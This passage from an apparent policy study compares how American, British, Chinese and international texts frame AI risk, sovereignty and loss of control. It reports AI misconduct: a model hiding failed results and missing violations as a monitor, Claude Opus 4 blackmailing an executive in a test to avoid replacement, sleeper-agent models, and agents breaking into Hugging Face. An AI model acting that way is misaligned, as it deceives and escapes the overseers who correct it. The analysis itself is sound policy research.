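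Three months later, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, American officials used "sovereignty" in a different sense. The delegation rejected global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Dallas Express' *U.S. Reveals Tech Corps, Financing, And Standards To Power Global AI Adoption* (2026) explained that this meant countries should use cutting-edge technology while keeping control over their data. The delegation was offering these countries American technology. Its leader, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

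The American delegation told states to refuse global governance because they were sovereign, which is almost the exact opposite of Browne's case for a treaty. An advocate who talks about sovereignty in Washington will find that officials already use the word, and that they treat international bodies as the threat to it.

Trump came closer to the substance of the sovereignty argument, though not its wording, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It rescinded Biden's memorandum, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called outdated and said had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Trump sought a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary and told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay.

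One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Companies that repeatedly act against the policy can lose their contracts, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. This is a sovereignty concern, but the threat comes from a supplier or a hostile state rather than from the AI itself.

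The clause could make a misaligned system harder to stop. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model already in military use could not shut it down without first persuading the government. Officials can reply that a private company able to switch off the army's software would have a veto over an elected government, and that the military can switch the system off itself. That reply is strong if the military notices the problem in time.

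NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and "take corrective action as needed", and directs agencies to prioritise research on controllability. Its definition of incident response is narrower, covering only degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether from malfunctions or attacks. An AI agent that performed well while covertly pursuing its own goal would not clearly fit either category. The memorandum mentions deaths only as casualties of war, in saying that Trump expects AI to protect American troops and reduce harm to civilians.

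Readers outside government mainly noticed the memorandum's push for faster AI adoption. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, said the memorandum gave civil liberties only nominal support. The memorandum's text supports both readings, although Biden had also wanted faster military adoption.

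Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It aimed to strengthen cyber defences, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order lets developers give the government access to their most capable systems for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. The final order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and therefore excludes Gladstone's central remedy. RedState's *Musk and Sacks Fought It. Trump Signed the AI Order Anyway* (2026) welcomed this clause as a hard line.

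The Washington think tank CSIS considered the order light-touch and took it as a sign that advocates of faster AI development still dominated the administration (*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). It also questioned why the Treasury would lead a new clearinghouse for AI cyber threats when most of the government's technical expertise sits elsewhere. Outsiders could not easily judge how the reviews would work. In September, a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

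### From "hoax" to conditional guardrails

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. About a week later he suggested that the government would watch the industry closely through the Department of Justice. By the end of the month he had signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding", with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight of frontier development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

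On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had begun to call all AI "super intelligence", so a promise to lead in it does not commit the country to building AI that far exceeds human abilities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

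The task force's stated purpose is broader than security, although the choice of an intelligence chief looks like a textbook case of securitisation. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Trump as writing that the task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. It was to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. It did not receive exceptional powers, and *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that it has no statutory authority.

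The White House's AI task force received its first tasks on 15 October 2026, when it adopted a charter and began a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the president's science advisers will report to the task force on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Under the third subject, the advisers could ask whether people can still direct and correct advanced systems, but the phrase could equally cover legal responsibility for ordinary mistakes.

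Incidents seem to have shaped the task force's agenda. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. According to a White House account of the meeting, which Stan cites from Bloomberg, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

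Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the author of the Council on Foreign Relations article, saw the task force's rationale as identifying new risks, "especially those posed by adversaries". Nguyen wanted the task force to avoid overregulation and maintain a durable edge over China. Its first case fits Nguyen's description poorly, because a test model that files visa applications is not an adversary's weapon.

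Trump's language softened in November. Early in the month he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Bloomberg reported on 19 November that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

These remarks allow for safety measures, but how much caution is acceptable depends on how fast China is moving, regardless of what the AI itself might do. Someone who makes the sovereignty argument would object that a guardrail against losing control of a superintelligence is worth having even if it narrows the US lead. Trump did not address that objection. He had rejected the deaths argument in September and accepted guardrails by November, but nothing he said shows that the sovereignty argument had persuaded him.

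### Which threats came with which remedies

The table gives the four answers in date order. "Deaths" means deaths that AI might cause, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Text | Source of the threat | What would be lost | Deaths mentioned? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues, February 2024 | Thieves and hostile users; the AI itself | Control over advanced AI, global security | Yes, up to extinction | Licensing, export controls, an international agency |
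| White House memorandum NSM-25, October 2024 | Misuse, unintended harm, competitors | Democratic institutions, rights, the technological edge | Not in its policy section | Voluntary testing, faster adoption with safeguards |
| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rival states | Technological dominance | Only as "lives at stake" where unpredictable AI is used | Faster innovation, fewer regulations |
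| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | The AI itself; foreign adversaries | Human oversight, infrastructure, civil liberties | Harm to humanity, without a death toll | Compulsory federal testing |
| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Foreign powers and international bodies | National independence | Not from AI | American technology and standards |
| Defence act's steering committee, December 2025 | Adversaries; future AI systems | Military advantage | Not in its main tasks | Forecasts, then a policy for adoption and oversight |
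| White House cybersecurity order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Secure networks, the lead in AI | Not among its stated aims | Better cyber defence, voluntary review |
| White House memorandum NSPM-11, June 2026 | Adversaries and AI suppliers | Command over military AI | Casualties of war | Faster adoption, tighter contracts |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | AI incidents and careless companies | Leadership in AI, Americans' interests | Not in its stated purpose | A scientific report, incident reporting |

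The texts that most clearly treat AI itself as a threat are a Senate bill and a consultants' report that carried a government disclaimer. The presidential documents, which direct agencies, are mostly about adversaries and competitors. The steering committee is a partial exception, since its legal duties cover the risks of systems that do not yet exist.

Officials also rarely mentioned deaths from AI, but they did not make the sovereignty argument either. They usually wrote about the loss of a national lead. They did not warn in any of the passages above that an uncontrolled AI would take power from every government, including their own. We can therefore learn a good deal from the American record about security arguments in which the adversary is another country, but very little about how the government would respond to Browne's version.

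Texts about rivals tend to recommend speed, while texts about the AI itself tend to recommend testing, which matches what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found when they counted themes in American writing on AI. But the link is weaker than the table suggests. Biden wrote about democratic institutions and Trump about dominance, yet both settled on voluntary access to new models before release. Trump's administration then asked companies for more reporting in October while keeping its goal of leading the world. The most likely reason is that AI agents had begun to cause incidents that officials could not ignore, though the order of events alone cannot prove this.

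## British, Chinese and international documents

Two British prime ministers have warned that people might lose control of AI. Rishi Sunak did so in 2023, alongside a statement about extinction. Andy Burnham did so three years later, but talked about who should govern. We compare British, Chinese and international documents on the same points as the American ones: where the threat comes from, what would be lost, whether they mention deaths, and what remedy they propose.

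### How Britain's Safety Institute became a Security Institute

Sunak said in October 2023 that, in the most extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the sentence on extinction that hundreds of prominent people had signed that May, then told the public not to lose sleep over the risk. Earlier that year he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of progress had surprised even them, and that they expected it to greatly affect jobs, national security and the work of government. In September 2023, the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that AI would fundamentally change relations between nations.

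Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration there. It warns of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional, and attributes part of the danger to the difficulty of controlling AI and aligning it with human intent. It gives no death toll, and it proposes joint research and further summits.

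In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or free speech. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the new name as reflecting a focus on larger-scale risks, including cybersecurity.

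Under the institute's new name, British ministers and officials still describe risks from AI itself as well as from people who might misuse it. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The head of MI5 has also warned of autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as a peer reminded the House of Lords in January 2026 (the exchange is in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). When asked the next month how the government defined loss of control, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began with models that behave in unintended or unforeseen ways. The House of Lords Library finds that current and previous governments have acknowledged the risk.

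So the institute took on new threats under the word "security" without dropping this one. It gained no new powers with the name, however. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, but the institute cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model and depends on companies' goodwill.

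Ministers meanwhile used very different language for different audiences. In *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, David Lammy told the UN Security Council that superintelligence was on the horizon. A few months later, in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026), called AI the engine of economic and hard power, and said "We are in a race for the future". Kendall, who had also promised to win the race, gave a fair summary of the problem in another speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, saying that such races begin when rival countries glimpse a new technology and rush to build it first.

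### Burnham and Trump at the United Nations

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his first speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said fundamental decisions about AI "must be taken by elected governments who serve working people". He promised to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, where he wants countries to agree on common principles and standards. In his own speech a few hours earlier, Donald Trump had rejected any worldwide scheme for controlling AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'*.

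In the same speech, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, so he did not answer Trump by choosing between Washington and global rules. He also asked security chiefs to start work on a national centre against disinformation from hostile states, and accused Russia of spending about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information. Carter (2026), in *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*, thought he was presenting Britain as a possible bridge between countries.

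Britain and the United States can carry out one half of the speech, protecting power stations together, without anyone else's consent. The other half, global standards, needs the agreement of a president who had just refused it. The follow-up was also modest. On 12 October the institute set out the technical practices it thought AI developers most urgently needed, but said it was not seeking to make any of them compulsory (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

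Researchers, including one from Anthropic, warned the prime minister of catastrophe that autumn, and he acknowledged risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones tried to avoid the dispute over extinction. He wrote to Burnham and to the heads of the UN and the OECD that opinion ranged from the end of humanity to marketing hype, and that "Either way, governments must now step in". Jones wanted a treaty for the regulated development of superintelligence, not a ban. His "either way" is hasty, since a treaty would be a strange response to hype, but the letter shows him looking for an argument that does not depend on an estimate of deaths.

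### The institute's letter

On 29 November the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors. Companies already use AI agents to write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that researchers would call this process recursive self-improvement if it needed no people. More capable AI would do more research, which would produce more capable AI. The institute is unsure how far or how fast this will go, and thinks progress could slow down as well as speed up.

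In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell made an argument with four steps:

1. AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
2. Nobody knows a method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence suggests that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.
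3. As AI systems take over more of the research, people may become less able to monitor them.
4. Capabilities could therefore advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them.

They called the conclusion highly uncertain but added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, a passage Josh Self (2026) quotes in *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*. A government that waits for proof could therefore act too late.

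*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures behind the letter. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures support the first step, although AI may lead work that still needs people, and a high bill for agents is not a measure of how much they discovered.

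The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are relevant to the second and third steps. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When the institute had it review transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. These misses matter because companies increasingly rely on AI to check AI. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

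None of the four steps mentions a hostile state or requires an estimate of deaths. De Zoete and Burnikell described the stakes only as "potentially significant consequences for harm". The argument also did not depend on an AI takeover, because a government has reason to worry about a technology it cannot oversee even before that technology tries to take control.

### The Manchester Compact

The next day Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" and that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails:

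- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is the most demanding, and it requires something the institute had just told Burnham nobody knows how to guarantee. A strict interpretation would rule out models that companies already sell, while a loose one would add little to the other three guardrails. Des Browne starts from much the same technical premise and concludes that states should ban superintelligence, a conclusion Burnham has not drawn.

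At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its risks. The government's latest budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. Much of this money is for defence against attackers. After a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. The attack's speed and nature suggested to him that the attackers had used AI tools.

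The news release gives no death count and does not mention extinction. Burnham's case rests on control, and his statement comes closest to the sovereignty argument of those by heads of government considered so far. But he left out the argument's second premise. He did not say that an uncontrolled AI would take over Britain's territory, laws or armed forces, or that every other state would lose the same things. The phrase "elected governments" could also be a rebuke to technology companies, which have no mandate from voters even if their models are obedient.

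The phrase would be awkward in a G20 agreement, because the group includes China and Saudi Arabia. Burnham's core principle for other countries refers to "humans" retaining control, which any government can endorse, including an unelected one. This wording makes the compact easier to sign, but it also removes the democratic half of his argument.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain has an opportunity to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. British law may take longer, since Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill. A Commons committee had just listed gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory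 access to models and of a power to stop dangerous development (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Burnham is therefore asking other states to accept checks that British law does not currently require.

### What sovereignty means in Chinese texts

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative treats sovereignty as freedom from interference by other states. It calls on countries that supply AI products abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the recipient countries, and it opposes using AI to manipulate another country's public opinion or meddle in its internal affairs and social system. It also objects to exclusive blocs and technological barriers, which fits China's opposition to American export controls on chips.

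The initiative treats loss of control separately from sovereignty. It asks developers to make AI more predictable and to ensure that it always remains under human control, which is close to the principle Burnham stated three years later. But it describes badly controlled AI as a threat to people in general, and only foreign governments and companies as threats to sovereignty. Browne's argument depends on connecting loss of control to sovereignty.

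China's AI Safety Governance Framework also treats sovereignty and loss of control separately. The national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The first version warned of AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. It mentioned sovereignty in a separate passage on people who use AI to spread disinformation and interfere in other countries. Version 2.0 gave more attention to loss of control and made preventing it part of a basic principle. It referred to dangers to humanity's survival and development, but gave no estimate of deaths. It also recommended emergency measures, such as circuit breakers to halt a system in extreme situations. The framework guides companies and the people who write technical standards, but it is not a law.

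So a Chinese official could accept that AI might escape human control and still take "sovereignty" as a reason to keep foreign inspectors out. American officials used the word in a similar way in New Delhi. But China's initiative supports UN discussions about an international body to govern AI, while Trump rejects any global scheme.

The United States and China have agreed on human control at least once. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a useful precedent, but it required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine. Both would have to give up far more to accept a limit on training more capable models.

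The shared language also hides a difference in meaning, because in a one-party state "human control" can mean the party's control over citizens as well as machines.

### The International AI Safety Report and the European code

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and to which more than 30 countries nominate expert advisers. The 2026 edition lists loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use, so the scenario does not require a hostile actor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some experts fear outcomes as bad as extinction and that others find loss of control implausible. They do not estimate a death toll, and they leave policy recommendations to governments.

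Their main worry about evidence was that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. That worry has since become more pressing, and the institute's result for GPT-6.2 Astra is a striking example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. A shared research agenda is a mild form of cooperation, since no government has to give up an advantage.

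The European Union went further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess for the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes of loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which Stix and colleagues graded scenarios by severity, includes the code among several laws and policies that use the term "loss of control".

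The code does mention deaths in its deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to make an initial report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the company's systems. Authorities can still contain a failing grid or an escaped model if they hear quickly, so the shorter deadlines don't imply that Europeans value infrastructure above people. They do show that regulators treat lost control as urgent before anyone has died.

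The code's remedy is regulation rather than diplomacy. Companies that want to sell their models in Europe must assess and reduce the danger, wherever they are based. This gives the EU some influence over American and Chinese developers without a treaty, but the code does not cover models that developers never offer in Europe.

### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September leaders issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and insisted that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution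 that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The original list included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China or Britain.

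The leaders wrote about safety and security in general terms and mentioned neither deaths nor national sovereignty. AI executives described the dangers more starkly. At the UN two days later, Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and he and other company heads asked for regulation (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

In November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies. The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada released as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, as well as risks from growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". The signatories promised common methods for evaluating models and a public repository of non-sensitive results.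 They also stated that no single state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. A government can accept this practical argument for cooperation whatever it thinks about extinction.

### Does treating AI as the threat lead to cooperation?

| Text | Source of the threat | What would be lost | Deaths mentioned? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Foreign interference; poorly controlled AI | National independence, human control | No | Domestic safeguards, a UN-based body |
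| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Misuse; AI that people cannot control | Safety, rights | "Catastrophic" harm, without a toll | Joint research, more summits |
| EU code, July 2025 | Misuse; the AI itself | Health, safety, rights, human control | As reportable incidents | Risk assessment and reporting by companies |
| China's Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Misuse; technical flaws; the AI itself | Social stability, human control | Danger to human survival, without a toll | Technical controls, standards |
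| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | Misuse; malfunctions | Depends on the risk | Yes, up to extinction | None recommended |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | The AI itself | Safety, security, human control | No | Testing, shared reporting, perhaps a new institution |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Misuse; the AI itself | Safety, security | No | Common evaluations |
| Burnham's statement, November 2026 | Self-improving AI; attackers | Control by humans and elected governments | No | A G20 compact, better cyber defence |

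Every text in the table treats AI itself as a source of danger, and most propose some cooperation across borders. The American texts name rivals more often and propose less cooperation. At first sight, then, texts that present AI itself as a danger also tend to propose cooperation.

The comparison is unfair because leaders write joint declarations in order to cooperate. The link is weaker when a single government writes for its own companies. The EU code and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate both treat loss of control as a real danger, and both respond with testing inside their own markets. Fear of another state can also lead to cooperation, as in Burnham's defence partnership with Washington, but that kind of cooperation unites allies against a rival, while a limit on superintelligence needs the rival to take part.

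A country's position in the AI industry may explain its stance on global rules as much as its view of the threat does. Most of the governments that signed the September call have no frontier developer, so global rules would constrain other countries more than their own. China has frontier developers but less access to advanced chips, and would gain from an agreement that removed technological barriers. The United States has the most to lose from a limit, and Trump does not want one.

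Britain is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and the government depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for early access to their models. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis two days before his statement and pressed them on how worried they were. He asked companies to be transparent but did not tell any of them to slow down.

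## What witnesses have told legislators, and how legislators answered

At a legislative hearing, we can see which parts of an argument elected members take up, because outsiders make their case in public and members respond within minutes. Governments usually write strategies and declarations in private. On 25 June 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which exists to study competition with the CCP, heard from three witnesses, two of whom warned that people might lose control of AI. The committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) is the full transcript.

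A week before the hearing, the House Select Committee on China announced in *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) that it would examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by calling the contest a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army. He said that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". It is unclear whether he meant that China or the AGI would do this. He also said that nobody should release such a system, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe.

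### Beall's two races

Mark Beall worked on AI at the Pentagon and co-founded Gladstone AI, the company that wrote the State Department's action plan. By 2025 he was working for an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network. He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first, which he called an ancient game with new pieces, was for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. The second was towards superintelligence, and he described it as "humanity against time".

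Beall said that such systems, in the wrong hands and without guardrails, could destroy electricity grids, develop incurable viruses and empty every bank account in the world. He gave no death toll. Only the viruses mainly threaten life, while the other two harms would stop a country from functioning, which is closer to the sovereignty argument.

He grouped his proposals under three headings: protect, promote and prepare. To protect American technology, he wanted tighter controls on chips, citing an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China the previous year. To promote it, he wanted the country to dominate through "deregulation and acceleration", with armed forces twice as lethal at half the cost. To prepare, he asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and of weaponisation. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted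 a narrow dialogue with China about guardrails that each side could verify.

The trouble with this plan is that the same companies are running both races, with the same chips and often the same models. A more capable model that helps American firms win customers is also a step towards superintelligence. Beall came closest to answering this when Representative Darin LaHood asked about state AI laws. He said that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so the United States could keep its lead by accelerating and slowing China down. That makes sense for the first race, but in the second a lead helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. Beall did not say when acceleration should stop.

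Beall (2025) was blunter in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", that the United States might need a treaty, and that the country could face an existential crisis. When he spoke, he left out the treaty, said "crisis" instead of "existential crisis", and described the danger as very advanced systems that people might lose control of. The spoken version is roughly twice as long, so he did not make these changes to save time. A few weeks earlier, in a talk titled *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he had ranked AGI above great-power competition as a challenge and raised the possibility of nationalisation. He may well have been adjusting to a committee that cares most about China, though the transcript does not show his reasons.

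Beall's request for classified testing has had mixed results. The Risk Evaluation Act, which two U.S. senators introduced that September, includes "standardized and classified testing" of advanced systems. Donald Trump's cybersecurity order of June 2026 also called for classified benchmarking, as the chair of a House subcommittee noted in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. But the chair described the benchmarking as a way to measure AI's cyber capabilities, which is only part of what Beall wanted.

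### Clark's claim that America can manage the risk

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the committee that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient", because the country also had to get safety right. He expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. As an example of what could go wrong, he described a test of the company's Claude Opus 4 model. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in such tests, and that nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

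For deliberate misuse, Clark had evidence that American models were safer. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, he reported giving 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It refused four, while two Claude models refused 12 and 13. For accidents, however, his main example was an American model. He was confident because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, sometimes working with the government. This helps, but finding a problem does not fix it. Thirteen months later, the agents of an American company, OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face.

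Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark directly whether the blackmail should worry him. Clark said no, because the companies do this research openly, and suggested that severe risks could come from Chinese models, where Americans would not find out. Dunn's next question was whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's own research had shown it was possible to build such a "sleeper agent", and that checking one model for it would take a team about a month. Dunn went on to ask another witness about red lines for China. A question about an American model had become a discussion of Chinese ones within a couple of minutes, and it was the witness who changed the subject. (Clark's company also competes with DeepSeek.)

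Representative Dusty Johnson wondered whether safety would slow the country down. Clark said he saw no trade-off so far, and compared AI safety to the seat belts and airbags that helped sell cars. Johnson said he wanted to believe this. He was right to be doubtful, because Clark's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that there is a trade-off.

The third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, said that too much safety could "absolutely" reduce speed. In his prepared statement, Mahnken (2025) wrote that America could lose by letting its fears slow it down or by carelessly letting China steal its innovations. He also suspected, wrongly, that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about the risks of AI. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned about AI seizing control, had come out nine months earlier.

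Mahnken was also the only person at the hearing to use the word "sovereignty". He said allies would have more of it if they could buy technology from democracies instead of from China, which is the argument for reducing dependence on a foreign supplier.

### Tokuda's question and the next one

Several members wanted to win the race but were uneasy about where it led. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project and thought the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for the rest of the world. Nobody challenged the underlying assumption that the country could control what it had built. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed something like a Geneva Convention for AI, mainly to restrain America's adversaries, and repeated that the United States had to win. Beall suggested that the United States be clear about what it wants on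 nuclear and strategic stability, autonomous weapons, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ran out just after Beall compared humans facing superintelligence to snails facing humans.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, came closest to the sovereignty argument. She spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and electricity, then turned to something "a bit existential". She credited Beall's testimony with showing that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats, so she had probably read his written statement. The AI race, she said, was also a race for control and governance. She then asked three questions:

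- Should Americans worry that authoritarian states such as China or Russia might lose control of their own AI systems?
- Could this have global consequences however well the United States managed its own systems?
- Could a loss of control by any country, "including our own", create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with?

Tokuda's third question is a cautious version of the argument's second premise, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would take power from every state. She asked only whether everyone would have to deal with it. But she treated the AI as an actor in its own right, as Des Browne would a year later, and she did not mention deaths. Her first two questions are awkward for anyone who sees AI as a contest, because if an accident in China could harm Americans, the United States has an interest in Chinese developers being careful, and perhaps in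 helping them.

She had predicted that she would run out of time, and asked for written answers. Moolenaar agreed. The published transcript has a blank space where the answers would go, but it also leaves out the witnesses' prepared statements, which certainly exist, so the witnesses may have replied.

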